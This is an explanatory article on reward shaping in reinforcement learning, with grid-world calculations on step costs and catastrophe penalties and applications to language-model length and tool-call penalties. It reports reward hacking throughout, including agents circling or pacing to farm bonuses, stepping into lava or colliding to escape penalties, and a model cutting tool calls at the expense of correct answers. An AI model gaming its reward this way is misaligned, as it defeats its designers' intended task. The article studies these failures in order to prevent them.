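# Reward shaping to reduce catastrophes and step counts in reinforcement-learning agents

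## What is added to the reward, and what is counted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer's choice of reward therefore determines what the agent learns to do. The simplest choice is a single reward for finishing the task. This often works badly, because an agent that starts by moving at random may take a very long time to finish even once, and a disaster earns the same zero reward as any other failure. Designers therefore add terms to the reward, such as a small penalty for every step, a penalty for a disaster or for coming near one, or a bonus for progress. This practice is usually called reward shaping.

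Much of the careful evidence about these terms comes from grid worlds, boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. They are toy problems, but they are small enough that one can compute exactly which behaviour a given reward favours.

### A walk past lava

For example, suppose an agent moves on a board with two rows of seven squares. It starts at the left end of the lower row, and the goal is at the right end of the same row. Lava runs below the five squares between them, and walls enclose the rest of the board. The direct route along the lower row takes six steps, five of them from squares that border the lava. The detour goes up, along the upper row and down again, and takes eight steps.

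Each square is a state, and the four moves (up, down, left, right) are the actions. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every state. One attempt at the walk is an episode. The goal and the lava are terminal states, so entering either ends the episode. If the agent has reached neither after 100 steps, the episode ends in a timeout. The states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state and the reward make up a Markov decision process, the standard formal model in reinforcement learning.

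The task reward, which represents the intended task, is +1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Entering lava ends the episode with a reward of 0. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many algorithms discount later rewards using a factor γ slightly below 1, which makes the return R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …. At γ = 0.99, the goal is worth 0.951 by the direct route and 0.932 by the detour, so discounting slightly favours shorter routes even before any penalty is added. The sums below are undiscounted unless stated otherwise.

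The floor is slippery, so a random move replaces the agent's chosen move with a probability of 0.1 (the slip probability). One in four random moves goes down, so each step from a square beside the lava has a 2.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The direct route has five such steps, which gives a total risk of 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12% (ignoring slips that only push the agent off its path briefly). On the detour, the agent must slip twice to reach the lava, and the risk stays below 1%. The five squares beside the lava are danger states because a catastrophe can follow from them almost immediately.

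The designer subtracts a step cost c from the reward at every step, and a catastrophe penalty P when the agent enters the lava. The agent learns from the result, called the training reward. Here are four possible episodes with c = 0.01 and P = 1.

| Episode | Steps | Task return | Training return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route to the goal | 6 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Detour to the goal | 8 | 1 | 0.92 |
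| Into the lava on the third step | 3 | 0 | −1.03 |
| Timeout | 100 | 0 | −1.00 |

The two successful walks earn the same task return, and burning up earns the same return as wandering until time runs out. If the designer cares about either difference, the reward has to include something that reflects it.

The main experiment on lava grids has nearly the same structure. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents on LavaCrossing, a nine-by-nine grid with a 324-step limit and one line of lava with a single opening. The reward is 0 for entering lava or timing out, regardless of how many steps the agent took. The reward for reaching the goal is 1 − 0.9 × (steps/324), which amounts to a penalty of a little under 0.003 per step that applies only when the agent reaches the goal.

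### Two purposes under one name

Designers add step costs and catastrophe penalties to change which policy is best. In the lava walk, the detour is two steps longer than the direct route, so a step cost of c favours the direct route by 2c, while a catastrophe penalty of P favours the detour by roughly 0.12P. Changing c or P can change which route is best. In effect, these terms change the task from reaching the goal to reaching it quickly and without burning.

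A progress bonus is instead meant to help the agent find the best policy for the task as it stands sooner. It rewards the agent for moving closer to the goal, so that the agent has something to learn from before it first gets there. The bonus should not change which policy is best.

Both kinds of term are called reward shaping, which causes much confusion. The theoretical literature mostly uses the name in the narrow sense. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes shaping as the use of additional training rewards to guide the learner. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) gives its purpose as faster learning, and warns that a careless change to the reward can alter the task itself, since the reward function is what identifies the task. In this sense, a step penalty need not be shaping. In one of the grid worlds from the 1999 paper,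 a penalty of 1 per step is the whole task reward, and the shaping is a separate term based on the distance to the goal.

Applied papers use the term "reward shaping" more loosely. In *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use it for reward terms meant to make a driving agent take account of risky behaviour, which changes what the agent ought to do. The "shaped" reward in *GridToPix* (2021), a study of agents that navigate and move furniture, can include a success reward, a progress reward and a step penalty.

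In a walking simulation, the two purposes blurred inside a single reward term. *Distributed Soft Actor-Critic with Multivariate Reward Representation and Knowledge Distillation* (2019) describes a penalty for crossed legs and a bonus for moving the pelvis, which the designers added because early agents crossed their legs or did not move. They also tried a bonus for bending the knees, presumably as a hint about how to walk. At a high weight, bending the knees became the goal itself, and the agents got stuck in a permanent crouch. At a low weight, the bonus had no visible effect, and the designers removed it.

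Ng and colleagues proved that bonuses of one particular form leave the best policy unchanged. People can easily misremember this as a guarantee about all shaping, and the practical danger is applying it to catastrophe penalties. A catastrophe penalty can change the best policy, and must be able to if it is meant to change the agent's final route. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explicitly disclaims the guarantee for rewards written by language models, because these can contain terms such as penalties for stagnation and do not follow the form covered by the proof.

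### The bicycle that rode in circles

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner used it for rewarding successive approximations to a behaviour that an animal would rarely produce unprompted. According to *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004), Skinner had written about the method in 1938 but first shaped an animal's behaviour by hand in 1943, when he trained a pigeon to do a sort of bowling.

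Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, applied reward shaping to a simulated bicycle, which an agent had to balance and then steer to a distant goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned reward on the half of each circle that headed roughly towards the goal and returned without being punished, so it could keep earning reward for as long as it stayed upright.

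A trainer shaping an animal's behavior by hand, as Skinner described, would have caught this, because the trainer stops rewarding an early approximation once the animal has mastered it and asks for something closer to the target. The bicycle's reward was a fixed formula that rewarded the same approach on every lap.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of teaching slides, illustrates the problem with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. Each move between positions costs 1, and the final move into the goal pays 100. If each forward move between positions also earns a bonus of 3, the direct trip earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Stepping forward and back again earns 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting or a step limit, the agent can repeat this forever, and after 107 round trips it has earned more than an agent that went straight to the goal.

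The lava walk goes wrong in the same way. Suppose the designer keeps the penalty of 0.01 per step and adds 0.05 for every step that brings the agent closer to the goal, with no deduction for steps away from it. Without slips, the direct route now earns 0.94 + 6 × 0.05 = 1.24. An agent that paces between two neighbouring squares earns 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 per round trip, or 1.50 over 50 round trips. Pacing until time runs out therefore earns more than the direct walk, even though its task return is zero. The agent earns still more if it paces for 47 round trips and then walks to the goal in the last six steps. This earns 1.41 + 1.24 = 2.65, but the agent takes 100 steps to reach the goal instead of six. A lower step limit does not fix this. With a limit of 80, pacing until time runs out earns only 1.20, less than the direct walk, but 37 round trips followed by the walk earn 2.35.

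Added rewards can also misdirect agents outside bicycle and grid tasks. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of playing to win.

One fix is to reward each piece of progress only once, which is closer to what Skinner's trainer does. In the furniture-moving task in *GridToPix*, the agents earn the progress reward only when they bring the furniture closer to the goal than it has been before in the episode. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, gives a completion bonus only on the first step at which the condition holds. Because the bulb stays seated, a bonus at every step would reward the robot for standing there until time ran out. A one-time bonus prevents the robot from collecting the same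 reward indefinitely, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* points out that even a one-time bonus can change which path is preferable.

### Four quantities

"Fewer catastrophes and fewer steps" can mean at least four things, and an added term may improve one while making another worse. The training return differs from all four because it includes the added term. In the lava walk with the progress bonus, an agent that paces until time runs out has a higher training return (1.50) than one that walks straight to the goal (1.24) because the bonus is so generous. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore use the added terms only in training and evaluate every agent on the task reward. If the task reward may be incomplete, a designer can also keep a hidden performance measure, which scores what the designer actually wants and is never given to the agent.

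*Catastrophes during training* are those that happen while the agent is still learning. They matter most when the agent trains on real equipment; in a simulator they may waste only time. For Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents without an added bonus, 61% of episodes in the first 50,000 training steps ended in lava.

Two agents can compare quite differently depending on whether catastrophes are counted as a share of episodes or per thousand training steps. An agent that burns after ten steps gets through 300 episodes in 3,000 training steps, while one that always runs to the limit of 324 steps gets through about nine.

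*Catastrophes by the finished policy* are those that still occur after learning has stopped. For the same agents without a bonus, the share of episodes ending in lava fell to 1.8% when the finished policy drew actions at random according to its probabilities, and to zero when it always took its most probable action. However, 22% of episodes timed out in the first case and 38% in the second, so the agents had learned to stay out of the lava more reliably than to get past it.

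An agent can have a low catastrophe count without learning to reach the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also trained agents with a bonus like the one in the bicycle example. It rewarded each reduction in straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalize moving away. In the first 500,000 training steps on LavaCrossing, 7.7% of these agents' episodes ended in lava, compared with 22.5% without the bonus. The 7.7% was the lowest rate of any condition in the experiment, but all ten agents were going round in loops and ended with a success rate of zero. Studies that report catastrophes should therefore also report successes and timeouts.

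*Steps per episode* measure how directly the agent reaches the goal. Here the average should include only successful episodes, because catastrophes can end episodes early and make the agent look quicker. An agent that turns into the lava on its second step has an average episode length of 2, although the shortest path to the goal takes 6 steps. An agent on the direct route, with the 10% slips described earlier, takes about six steps when it reaches the goal and about four when it ends up in the lava, so its average over all episodes is 5.8.

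Timeouts distort the average in the other direction, by an amount that depends on an arbitrary step limit. If nine episodes in ten reach the goal in six steps and the tenth times out, the average is 15.4 steps with a limit of 100 and 37.8 with a limit of 324.

Counting steps only in successful episodes can also mislead when the layout varies between episodes, because an agent that succeeds only on the easy layouts will have a low step count. A fair comparison therefore needs either the success rate alongside the step count or a set of layouts that both agents solve.

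*Training steps needed to learn* are different from the steps an agent takes in an episode, although papers often call both "steps". One agent may need 500,000 training steps to learn an eight-step walk while another needs two million to learn a six-step one, so the first learns faster but the second walks a shorter path. A progress bonus is meant to reduce the number of training steps, while a step cost is meant to shorten the path.

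Khabibullaev and Dandekar measure learning speed by the number of training steps an agent takes to succeed in 50% and in 80% of test episodes. Some agents never reach these rates, and leaving them out would make the reward they learned from look better than it is. To include every run, the researchers also record the success rate throughout the three million training steps and take the area under that curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that learns early scores close to 1, and one that never learns scores 0.

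## Setting the cost of a step

A step cost is the most direct way to make an agent hurry, but there are at least two others. The designer can rely on discounting alone, or reduce the goal reward with each step taken. MiniGrid, the library of grid worlds that includes LavaCrossing, does the latter with the goal reward described earlier, 1 − 0.9 × (steps/limit). All three methods give a quick success a higher return than a slow one, but they treat failure very differently.

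Suppose the agent stands on a longer board than before, 11 steps from the goal and one step from lava. Each episode is limited to 100 steps, the agent never slips, and there is no catastrophe penalty yet. The returns are as follows.

| Method | Goal in 11 steps | Goal in 50 steps | Lava in 1 step | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step cost of 0.05 | 0.45 | −1.50 | −0.05 | −5.00 |
| Discount factor of 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
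| Goal reward that shrinks with time | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

With discounting alone, a goal reached on step n is worth γⁿ⁻¹, which is tiny for large n but always positive. Lava is worth zero. An agent with any chance of reaching the goal therefore does better by trying to reach it than by stepping into lava, whatever the discount factor. The same holds for the shrinking goal reward, which never falls below 0.1 for a success.

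A step cost has no such floor, because it accumulates whether or not the agent succeeds. Entering the lava stops it from accumulating. In the table, an agent that needs 50 steps to reach the goal receives far less reward than one that enters the lava immediately.

### When lava beats the goal

With a step cost of c, reaching the goal in 11 steps returns 1 − 11c. Stepping into the lava on the first step, with a penalty of P, returns −c − P. If P is zero, the agent prefers the lava once c exceeds 0.1. At c = 0.2, the walk to the goal returns −1.2 and the lava returns −0.2 − P, so P must exceed 1 for the agent to prefer the goal.

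More generally, if the goal is n steps away and the lava is m steps away, the agent prefers the lava when (n − m)c > 1 + P. A fixed step cost is therefore awkward when layouts vary, because the agent's choice depends on how much farther away the goal is than the lava. Suppose the lava is adjacent, c = 0.05 and P = 0. The agent walks to a goal 11 steps away, so testing only that layout would reveal no problem. If the goal is 25 steps away, however, the agent jumps into the lava, because walking to the goal returns −0.25 and jumping returns −0.05.

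Adding discounting to the step cost doesn't help. At γ = 0.99, the break-even cost in the 11-step example falls slightly, from 0.100 to about 0.096, because discounting shrinks the distant goal reward more than the costs along the way.

A simple precaution is to keep c at or below 1/T, where T is the step limit. Then even a success on the last step returns at least zero, while every failure returns less than zero. MiniGrid's formula stays within this limit, since its deductions add up to at most 0.9.

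This protects an agent that can reach the goal. An agent that is still learning may not have found the goal yet, which leaves it choosing between lava and a timeout. With c = 0.01 and a limit of 100 steps, a timeout gives a total penalty of 1.00 and an immediate jump into lava gives 0.01 + P. P must be at least 0.99 to stop the jump from looking better, and the penalty of 1 in the lava walk is just above this. Alternatively, the designer can deduct the step cost for all remaining steps when the agent enters lava. Lava then carries the same total penalty as a timeout, and no step cost, however large, can make lava better than a goal the agent can reliably reach in time. If the routes carry a risk of lava, the designer also has to account for that risk when choosing P.

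A constant charge per step can change the best policy only when episodes vary in length, because longer episodes then incur the charge more times. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that shifting every reward by the same constant can change the best policy when some states end the episode. With the same negative reward on every step and nothing extra for the goal, the task is to reach any terminal state quickly. That works in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, because the only way to end the episode early is to reach the goal. If the valley also had a cliff, the agent could end the episode early by driving off it.

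### What discounting does with risk

Discounting can make a gamble with death attractive to an agent, though it never makes certain death attractive. At γ = 0.9, a certain arrival in 20 steps is worth 0.135, while a coin flip between arriving in five steps and never arriving is worth 0.328, so the agent takes the coin flip. The discount curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so the agent gains more by arriving very early than it loses by arriving very late or not at all.

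In *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, Koenig and Liu (2002) studied this for robots that could fall into traps, such as indoor staircases or steep outdoor slopes. The robot's main objective was to reach the goal, and its second was to do so quickly. They proved that if some plan is guaranteed to reach the goal, then using a cost per action without discounting ensures that the best plan is too. With discounting, this guarantee fails for both a cost per action and a reward at the goal. They interpret discounting as an optimistic attitude to uncertainty, which fits the coin flip above.

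This is consistent with the break-even calculation, in which an undiscounted step penalty sends the agent into the lava, because the lava ends the episode and its penalties, whereas a robot at the bottom of a staircase can keep accumulating penalties forever without reaching the goal. The robot's return therefore has no lower limit, and no finite reduction in steps along the way can justify the risk of falling. Discounting also weakens the deterrent, because an endless series of step penalties c then adds up to only c/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, falling down the stairs incurs the same total penalty as 100 undiscounted steps.

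The choice between a step cost and discounting depends partly on how the environment ends an episode, which designers often decide for convenience. Resetting the simulator after a fall saves computing time, but it also stops step costs from accumulating, so a fall that would have had an infinite total cost has a small one.

None of the three methods removes the conflict between speed and safety in the original lava walk, where the direct route has a 12% risk and the detour less than 1%. With no catastrophe penalty, the agent switches to the direct route at a step cost above roughly 0.05 or, with discounting alone, at a discount factor below roughly 0.94. With the shrinking goal reward, it switches if the step limit is shorter than about 20 steps. The step limit affects safety here, which designers rarely consider, because it determines how much reward the agent loses with each step.

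### Why a step cost can speed up learning

Step costs affect how fast an agent learns as well as how short its final route is. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) proved that either penalizing every action or changing the agent's initial values is enough to make finding a goal tractable for an agent that starts with no knowledge. Earlier work had concluded that, unless the learning method itself was extended, such agents could need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the task, even when actions have perfectly predictable effects.

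The mechanism is easiest to see in Q-learning, one of the two algorithms studied. The agent keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return it can expect from each action in each state. Suppose these estimates start at zero and only the goal gives a reward. Every step before the first success then leaves them at zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer any action and wanders at random. With a step cost, the estimate for an action falls as soon as the agent has tried it. Untried actions then have higher estimates, which draws the agent towards parts of the board it hasn't explored.

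Starting values can encourage exploration in the same way as a step penalty. In Müller and Kudenko's analysis, the first update lowers the value estimate whenever the reward is below (1 − γ) times the starting value. A reward of −0.01 with starting values of zero meets this condition, and so does a reward of zero with starting values of 1 and γ = 0.99. The second option encourages exploration without adding a penalty that the agent could avoid by dying.

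Once the agent has tried the lava, its estimate for that step settles at −c if there is no catastrophe penalty and no discounting. An untried action two squares away is worth −2c, because the agent must take two steps to reach it. The lava therefore looks better than exploring anything more than one square away. Unless the agent keeps making random moves, it may go on choosing the lava and never find the goal, even if the step cost is low enough that walking to the goal is the best policy. Koenig and Simmons proved the speed-up for tasks in which the agent is looking for a goal, so it may not carry over to boards with deadly exits.

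### From avoiding the bad exit to running into it

Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* uses a well-known example to show how the best policy changes with the step cost. *MDP*, an online tutorial, implements the same example. The board is four squares wide and three high, with a wall in the second square of the middle row. The top right square is an exit worth +1, and the square directly below it is an exit worth −1. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that hits a wall stays where it is. Each move earns −0.04, except a move into an exit, which earns only the exit's value.

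The expected return of any fixed policy is a straight line in the step cost, c. It equals the average value of the exits the policy reaches minus c times the average number of steps charged. *HW3 MDPs*, a university problem set built on this grid, gives this linearity as a hint. Policies that take fewer steps have flatter lines, so they become the best as c rises. Solving the grid without discounting gives these thresholds at which the best policy changes.

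| Step cost | What changes in the best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0221 | The agent takes no risk of entering the bad exit |
| Above 0.0221 | In the square below the bad exit, it moves left and accepts a 10% chance of slipping in |
| Above 0.0274 | In the square to the left of the bad exit, it moves up and accepts the same risk |
| Above 0.0448 | From the third square of the bottom row, it takes the short route past the bad exit |
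| Above 0.4526 | From the square below the bad exit, it walks in deliberately |
| Above 1.6497 | From the square to the left of the bad exit, it also walks in deliberately |

Under the most cautious policy, an agent in the square below the bad exit repeatedly walks into the bottom wall. It can't slip upwards while doing this, and it eventually slips left, after ten attempts on average. When the step cost is very low, the extra moves are worth making to avoid a one-in-ten chance of entering the bad exit.

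At the textbook's step cost of 0.04, the agent accepts some risk but still takes the long way round from the third square of the bottom row. Raising the cost to 0.045 is enough to change that route, and a designer could not tell from the value 0.04 alone that a threshold is so close.

The last two thresholds can be compared with the break-even rule. From the square below the bad exit, the good exit is three moves further away than the bad one, and P is 1. Without slips, the agent would walk into the bad exit at a step cost above 2/3. From the square to its left, where the good exit is only one move further away, the cost would have to exceed 2. Slips bring both thresholds down, because they lengthen the walk and may push the agent into the bad exit anyway. (Charging for the final move as well, as in the lava walk, shifts the thresholds a little.)

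### Charging language models for tokens and tool calls

Developers have recently used the same kind of step penalty to train language models, which tend to produce long answers when the training reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each one takes computing time. Tokens count as steps, and so do calls to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, which some models can use. A wrong answer corresponds to the lava because it lets the model end the episode in few steps.

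In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Each prompt gave a target length, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer minus 0.0003 for each token above or below the target. A correct answer more than 3,333 tokens off target therefore earned less than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. Targets ranged from 100 to 4,000 tokens, so this could happen when a prompt had a very short target and the correct answer was long. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a model trained across a decentralized network of computers, describes the same penalty with a few fixed targets, such as 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens.

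In a second version, Aggarwal and Welleck treated the target length as a maximum and multiplied the length term by correctness. A wrong answer then earned zero whatever its length, and a correct answer slightly over the limit still earned more than a wrong one. The first version scored about 1% below a comparable model trained without length targets. The second matched that model, often with up to half as many tokens as the first version. Accuracy still rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the length, so users had to give up some accuracy to get shorter answers.

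A step cost is subtracted from the reward, whereas MiniGrid's goal reward multiplies an efficiency term by success. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches when training models to make fewer tool calls, in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*. They report that when they added the efficiency reward to the correctness reward, the model obtained a higher reward by calling fewer tools without getting the answer right, which is similar to the agent that burns to save steps. Their final method, OTC, multiplies the two rewards, so a wrong answer earns nothing for using few tools.

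The table shows some of their results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, next to results from *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) on GAIA, a benchmark of longer tasks that require searching, reading files and running code. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning algorithms, and model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Study and model | Tool calls per question | Accuracy |
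|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 7B, PPO | 3.28 → 1.04 | 44.9% → 44.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, 3B, PPO | 1.74 → 1.01 | 40.3% → 35.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, 3B, GRPO | 1.43 → 1.01 | 40.4% → 44.4% |
| Ye and colleagues, 9B, low effort | 8.26 → 3.42 | 40.2% → 39.8% |
| Ye and colleagues, 27B, low effort | 10.66 → 5.20 | 51.3% → 57.4% |

Wang and colleagues compare their models with ones trained on correctness alone, so their figures come closer to isolating the effect of the penalty. Some of the gain that Ye and colleagues report may come from the extra training itself, because they compare against base models that did not receive it.

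Other researchers report conflicting effects of OTC on accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that OTC consistently loses accuracy on a 1.5B model, in one case by 14.2%. The researchers had no access to the official code and limited every method to one tool call, so this isn't a straightforward replication. In *ToolSciVer* (2026), a study of checking scientific claims, adding OTC's efficiency term cut calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and halved response length, while accuracy rose by 4 to 5 percentage points on two benchmarks. The effect on accuracy probably depends on how many of the original calls were useless. Ye and colleagues found that 68% of the calls in a sample of GAIA attempts were removable. For their 9B model, more than half of the reduction in calls came from attempts that had reached the limit of 20 calls, and almost all of those attempts had ended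 in a wrong answer.

A fixed penalty per call also has the problem seen with the 11-step and 25-step layouts, because hard questions need more calls than easy ones. Several methods therefore make the penalty depend on difficulty. AdaTIR's version cut calls by 44.4% on a mathematics competition and raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) reports 18% to 25% fewer calls and higher average scores than ordinary GRPO, but its method also encourages answers without tools, so these gains can't all be attributed to the penalty. Ye and colleagues estimate in advance how many calls each training question needs and base the penalty on the fraction of that budget used. One more call uses a third of a budget of 3, but a tenth of a budget of 10.

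Even a penalty that applies only to correct answers can make a model almost stop calling tools. When Ye and colleagues trained a 27B model with OTC, its tool calls collapsed to 0.01 per attempt after 300 training steps. The 4B and 9B models didn't collapse. OTC compares each attempt with the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same question, so the target falls as the model makes fewer calls. If one attempt succeeds without any calls, every call in the others lowers their reward. GRPO learns only from differences within a group of attempts, so once none of them make any calls, the penalty provides no training signal.

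Ye and colleagues responded by setting a fixed budget before training, penalizing attempts for missing evidence, and adding a known successful attempt to each group. They multiplied success by efficiency and capped the partial credit for failures so that a failed attempt couldn't score higher than a successful one. Their models didn't collapse at any size. Their 9B model still lost accuracy on four benchmarks of mostly two-step questions, where it had few useless calls to cut. On one of them, 2Wiki, its low-effort setting scored 63.2%, down from 75.8% before training.

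## Setting the penalty for a catastrophe

A step cost c and a catastrophe penalty P together set a price for a catastrophe, measured in steps. Suppose a short route kills the agent with probability 0.05, and a safe route takes 10 more steps. An agent that dies misses the goal reward of 1 and also loses P, so the risk on the short route costs it 0.05 × (1 + P) on average. The longer walk costs 10c. With c = 0.01, the safe route is better when 0.05 × (1 + P) exceeds 0.1, so P must exceed 1. (This ignores the steps that an agent saves by dying early, which make the short route slightly more attractive.)

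In general, the agent will take up to (1 + P)/c extra steps to avoid an otherwise certain catastrophe, and proportionally fewer to avoid a smaller risk. At P = 1 and c = 0.01, this limit is 200 steps, so the agent will take at most 10 extra steps to avoid a 5% risk. If the short route has only a 1% risk, the agent will take the same 10-step detour only when the limit exceeds 1,000 steps, which requires P > 9 with c unchanged.

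It may be easier to choose the most extra steps the agent should take to avoid a catastrophe, and calculate P from that limit, than to choose P directly. The limit also depends on c, which is easy to forget. If a designer doubles c to make the agent hurry but leaves P alone, the limit halves.

In the lava walk, the detour takes two extra steps and lowers the risk of burning by about 11 percentage points, so it is the better route if avoiding one burn is worth more than roughly 18 steps. With c = 0.01, avoiding a burn is worth 100 steps even when P = 0, because the agent still loses the goal reward when it burns.

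If every episode ends in either the goal or a catastrophe, the expected return without discounting is 1 − (1 + P)q − cN, where q is the probability of a catastrophe and N is the average number of steps. The best policy then depends only on the ratio (1 + P)/c, which is the number of extra steps worth taking to avoid one catastrophe. In the textbook grid from the previous section, P is 1 and the step penalty c is 0.04, so the ratio is 50 steps. The agent starts taking the long way round at about 45 steps and stops accepting any risk at about 90. Raising P to about 2.6 would therefore produce the most cautious policy at the same step penalty.

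### When standing still wins

If every route carries some risk, a high enough penalty P makes the agent stand still. Suppose every route to the goal has a risk of 0.02, the goal is 10 steps away, the limit is 100 steps and the step cost c is 0.01. Walking returns 0.98 − 0.02P − 0.10, and standing still until the timeout returns −1, so standing still is better once P exceeds 94. If steps are free, standing still returns zero and is better once P exceeds 49. Although a step cost can drive an agent into lava, here it raises the penalty at which standing still becomes better.

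The penalty P must therefore be large enough to make the agent careful and small enough to keep it walking, and sometimes no value does both. Suppose a quick route takes 10 steps, while a careful route takes 20 steps and has a 2% risk of catastrophe. The best choice depends on how risky the quick route is.

| Catastrophe penalty | Quick route has a 3% risk | Quick route has a 2.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
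| Below 9 | Quick route | Quick route |
| 9 to 89 | Careful route | Quick route |
| Above 90 | Stand still | Stand still |

In the last column, the careful route beats the quick one only when P exceeds 99, and by then standing still is better than both. So as the designer raises P, the agent switches from the quick route to standing still without ever taking the careful one.

Both failures appeared in a simulated hallway too narrow for two agents to pass each other. According to *Imagined Potential Games* (2024), an agent with a very high collision penalty kept so far from obstacles that it never entered the hallway. With a very low penalty, it collided on purpose, because backing up to let others through gave it large negative rewards and a collision ended them. The researchers stopped the deliberate collisions by giving the agent a reward of at least 0.01 for every step it survived. In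 an ordinary task with a time limit, such a reward also rewards the agent for standing still, so reaching the goal has to yield more total reward than waiting.

A designer can also penalize the agent for idling. In *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019), a vessel had to follow a path without hitting obstacles, and a collision carried a reward of −2,000. Standing still in a safe place would have earned zero, so the researchers subtracted a constant amount at every step. They chose the amount so that a vessel on a clear, straight course would receive a net reward of zero at a tenth of its maximum speed.

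An agent may stay in place even when the reward doesn't favour doing so. *Sight Over Site* (2025) describes a robot that learned to find good positions for inspecting objects. A timeout earned the same penalty as a collision, so the robot had little to gain by waiting for one, but during training it often rotated on the spot until time ran out. The researchers added a penalty for staying near one position for more than three steps, which helped the robot stop doing this. The robot seems to have failed to learn the best policy, and lowering the collision penalty might not have fixed the problem.

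A related calculation finds the crash rate at which a given reward makes driving no better than staying parked. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares three drives: one that succeeds, one that crashes halfway and one in which the car never moves. Suppose they return 10, −10 and −5, and the full route is 1 km long. Driving is then as good as staying parked when a quarter of drives succeed, since 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5. At that success rate, the car completes one full route for every three crashes. That is 2.5 km for three crashes, or about 0.83 km per crash. This reward therefore favours driving over staying parked even with one crash per kilometre, which no designer would accept.

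The penalty of 1 in the lava walk does badly on this test too, although it is large enough to make the agent take the detour in the original walk. With the goal 10 steps away and the same step cost and limit as above, an agent with no safer route would walk rather than time out unless its risk of burning exceeded 95%.

### Penalties large enough to rule out a catastrophe

If the agent can avoid catastrophes completely, the designer can look for a penalty that makes every avoidable catastrophe a bad choice. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that such a finite penalty always exists in their setting, and that making it larger does not harm the best policy. They add that the smallest such penalty is often impossible to compute. Larger penalties do no harm when a completely safe policy exists because an agent that never fails never incurs them. This result does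 not carry over to the example in which every route has a 2% risk.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derived a sufficient size for the penalty in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They first observe that a catastrophe can become unavoidable before it happens, as when a car is travelling too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. They call such a state irrecoverable and assume that a catastrophe follows within H steps of the action that makes it unavoidable.

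In the model, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and loses C on every step. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the discount factor is γ, and each action has a fixed result. The derivation compares the best possible outcome of a dangerous action with the worst possible outcome of a safe one.

- After a dangerous action, the agent collects at most r_max for H steps and then −C forever. The return is at most [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ).
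- After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever and collect at least r_min on every step. The return is at least r_min/(1 − γ).

The safe action is certain to be better if the first amount is smaller than the second. Rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 when H = 10 and 1.73 when H = 100. A longer delay requires a larger penalty because the agent can collect good rewards in the meantime and discounting shrinks distant penalties.

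These values look small because the agent receives the penalty on every step after the catastrophe. If the episode ends instead, the designer has to apply the whole sum at once, which is C/(1 − γ), or about 10.6 and 173. A one-time penalty of 0.11 would be a hundred times too small.

Without slips, the agent can always turn away from the lava, so the lava walk has no irrecoverable squares and H is 1. With a step cost of 0.01 and a goal reward of 1, the bound is about 0.02 per step, or a one-time penalty of about 2. A smaller penalty would work for this walk, but the bound has to cover every task with rewards in that range.

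The derivation assumes that a safe action lets the agent avoid catastrophes forever, so it no longer applies when the floor is slippery and even the detour has a small risk. Thomas and colleagues were mainly interested in simulated robots that move continuously, and they point out that safety is almost trivial on a small grid where actions have fixed results.

Thomas and colleagues' algorithm learns a model of how the robot moves and uses it to simulate short sequences of actions, so the agent can often meet a catastrophe in the model before meeting it in the environment. The algorithm updates C using the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. They tried H = 5 and H = 10 and chose 10 because it worked slightly better. They tested the method on four simulated bodies, including a hopper and a humanoid, and reported returns comparable to several other safety methods, with far fewer violations.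 They removed the usual bonus for staying upright because it would have rewarded safety indirectly.

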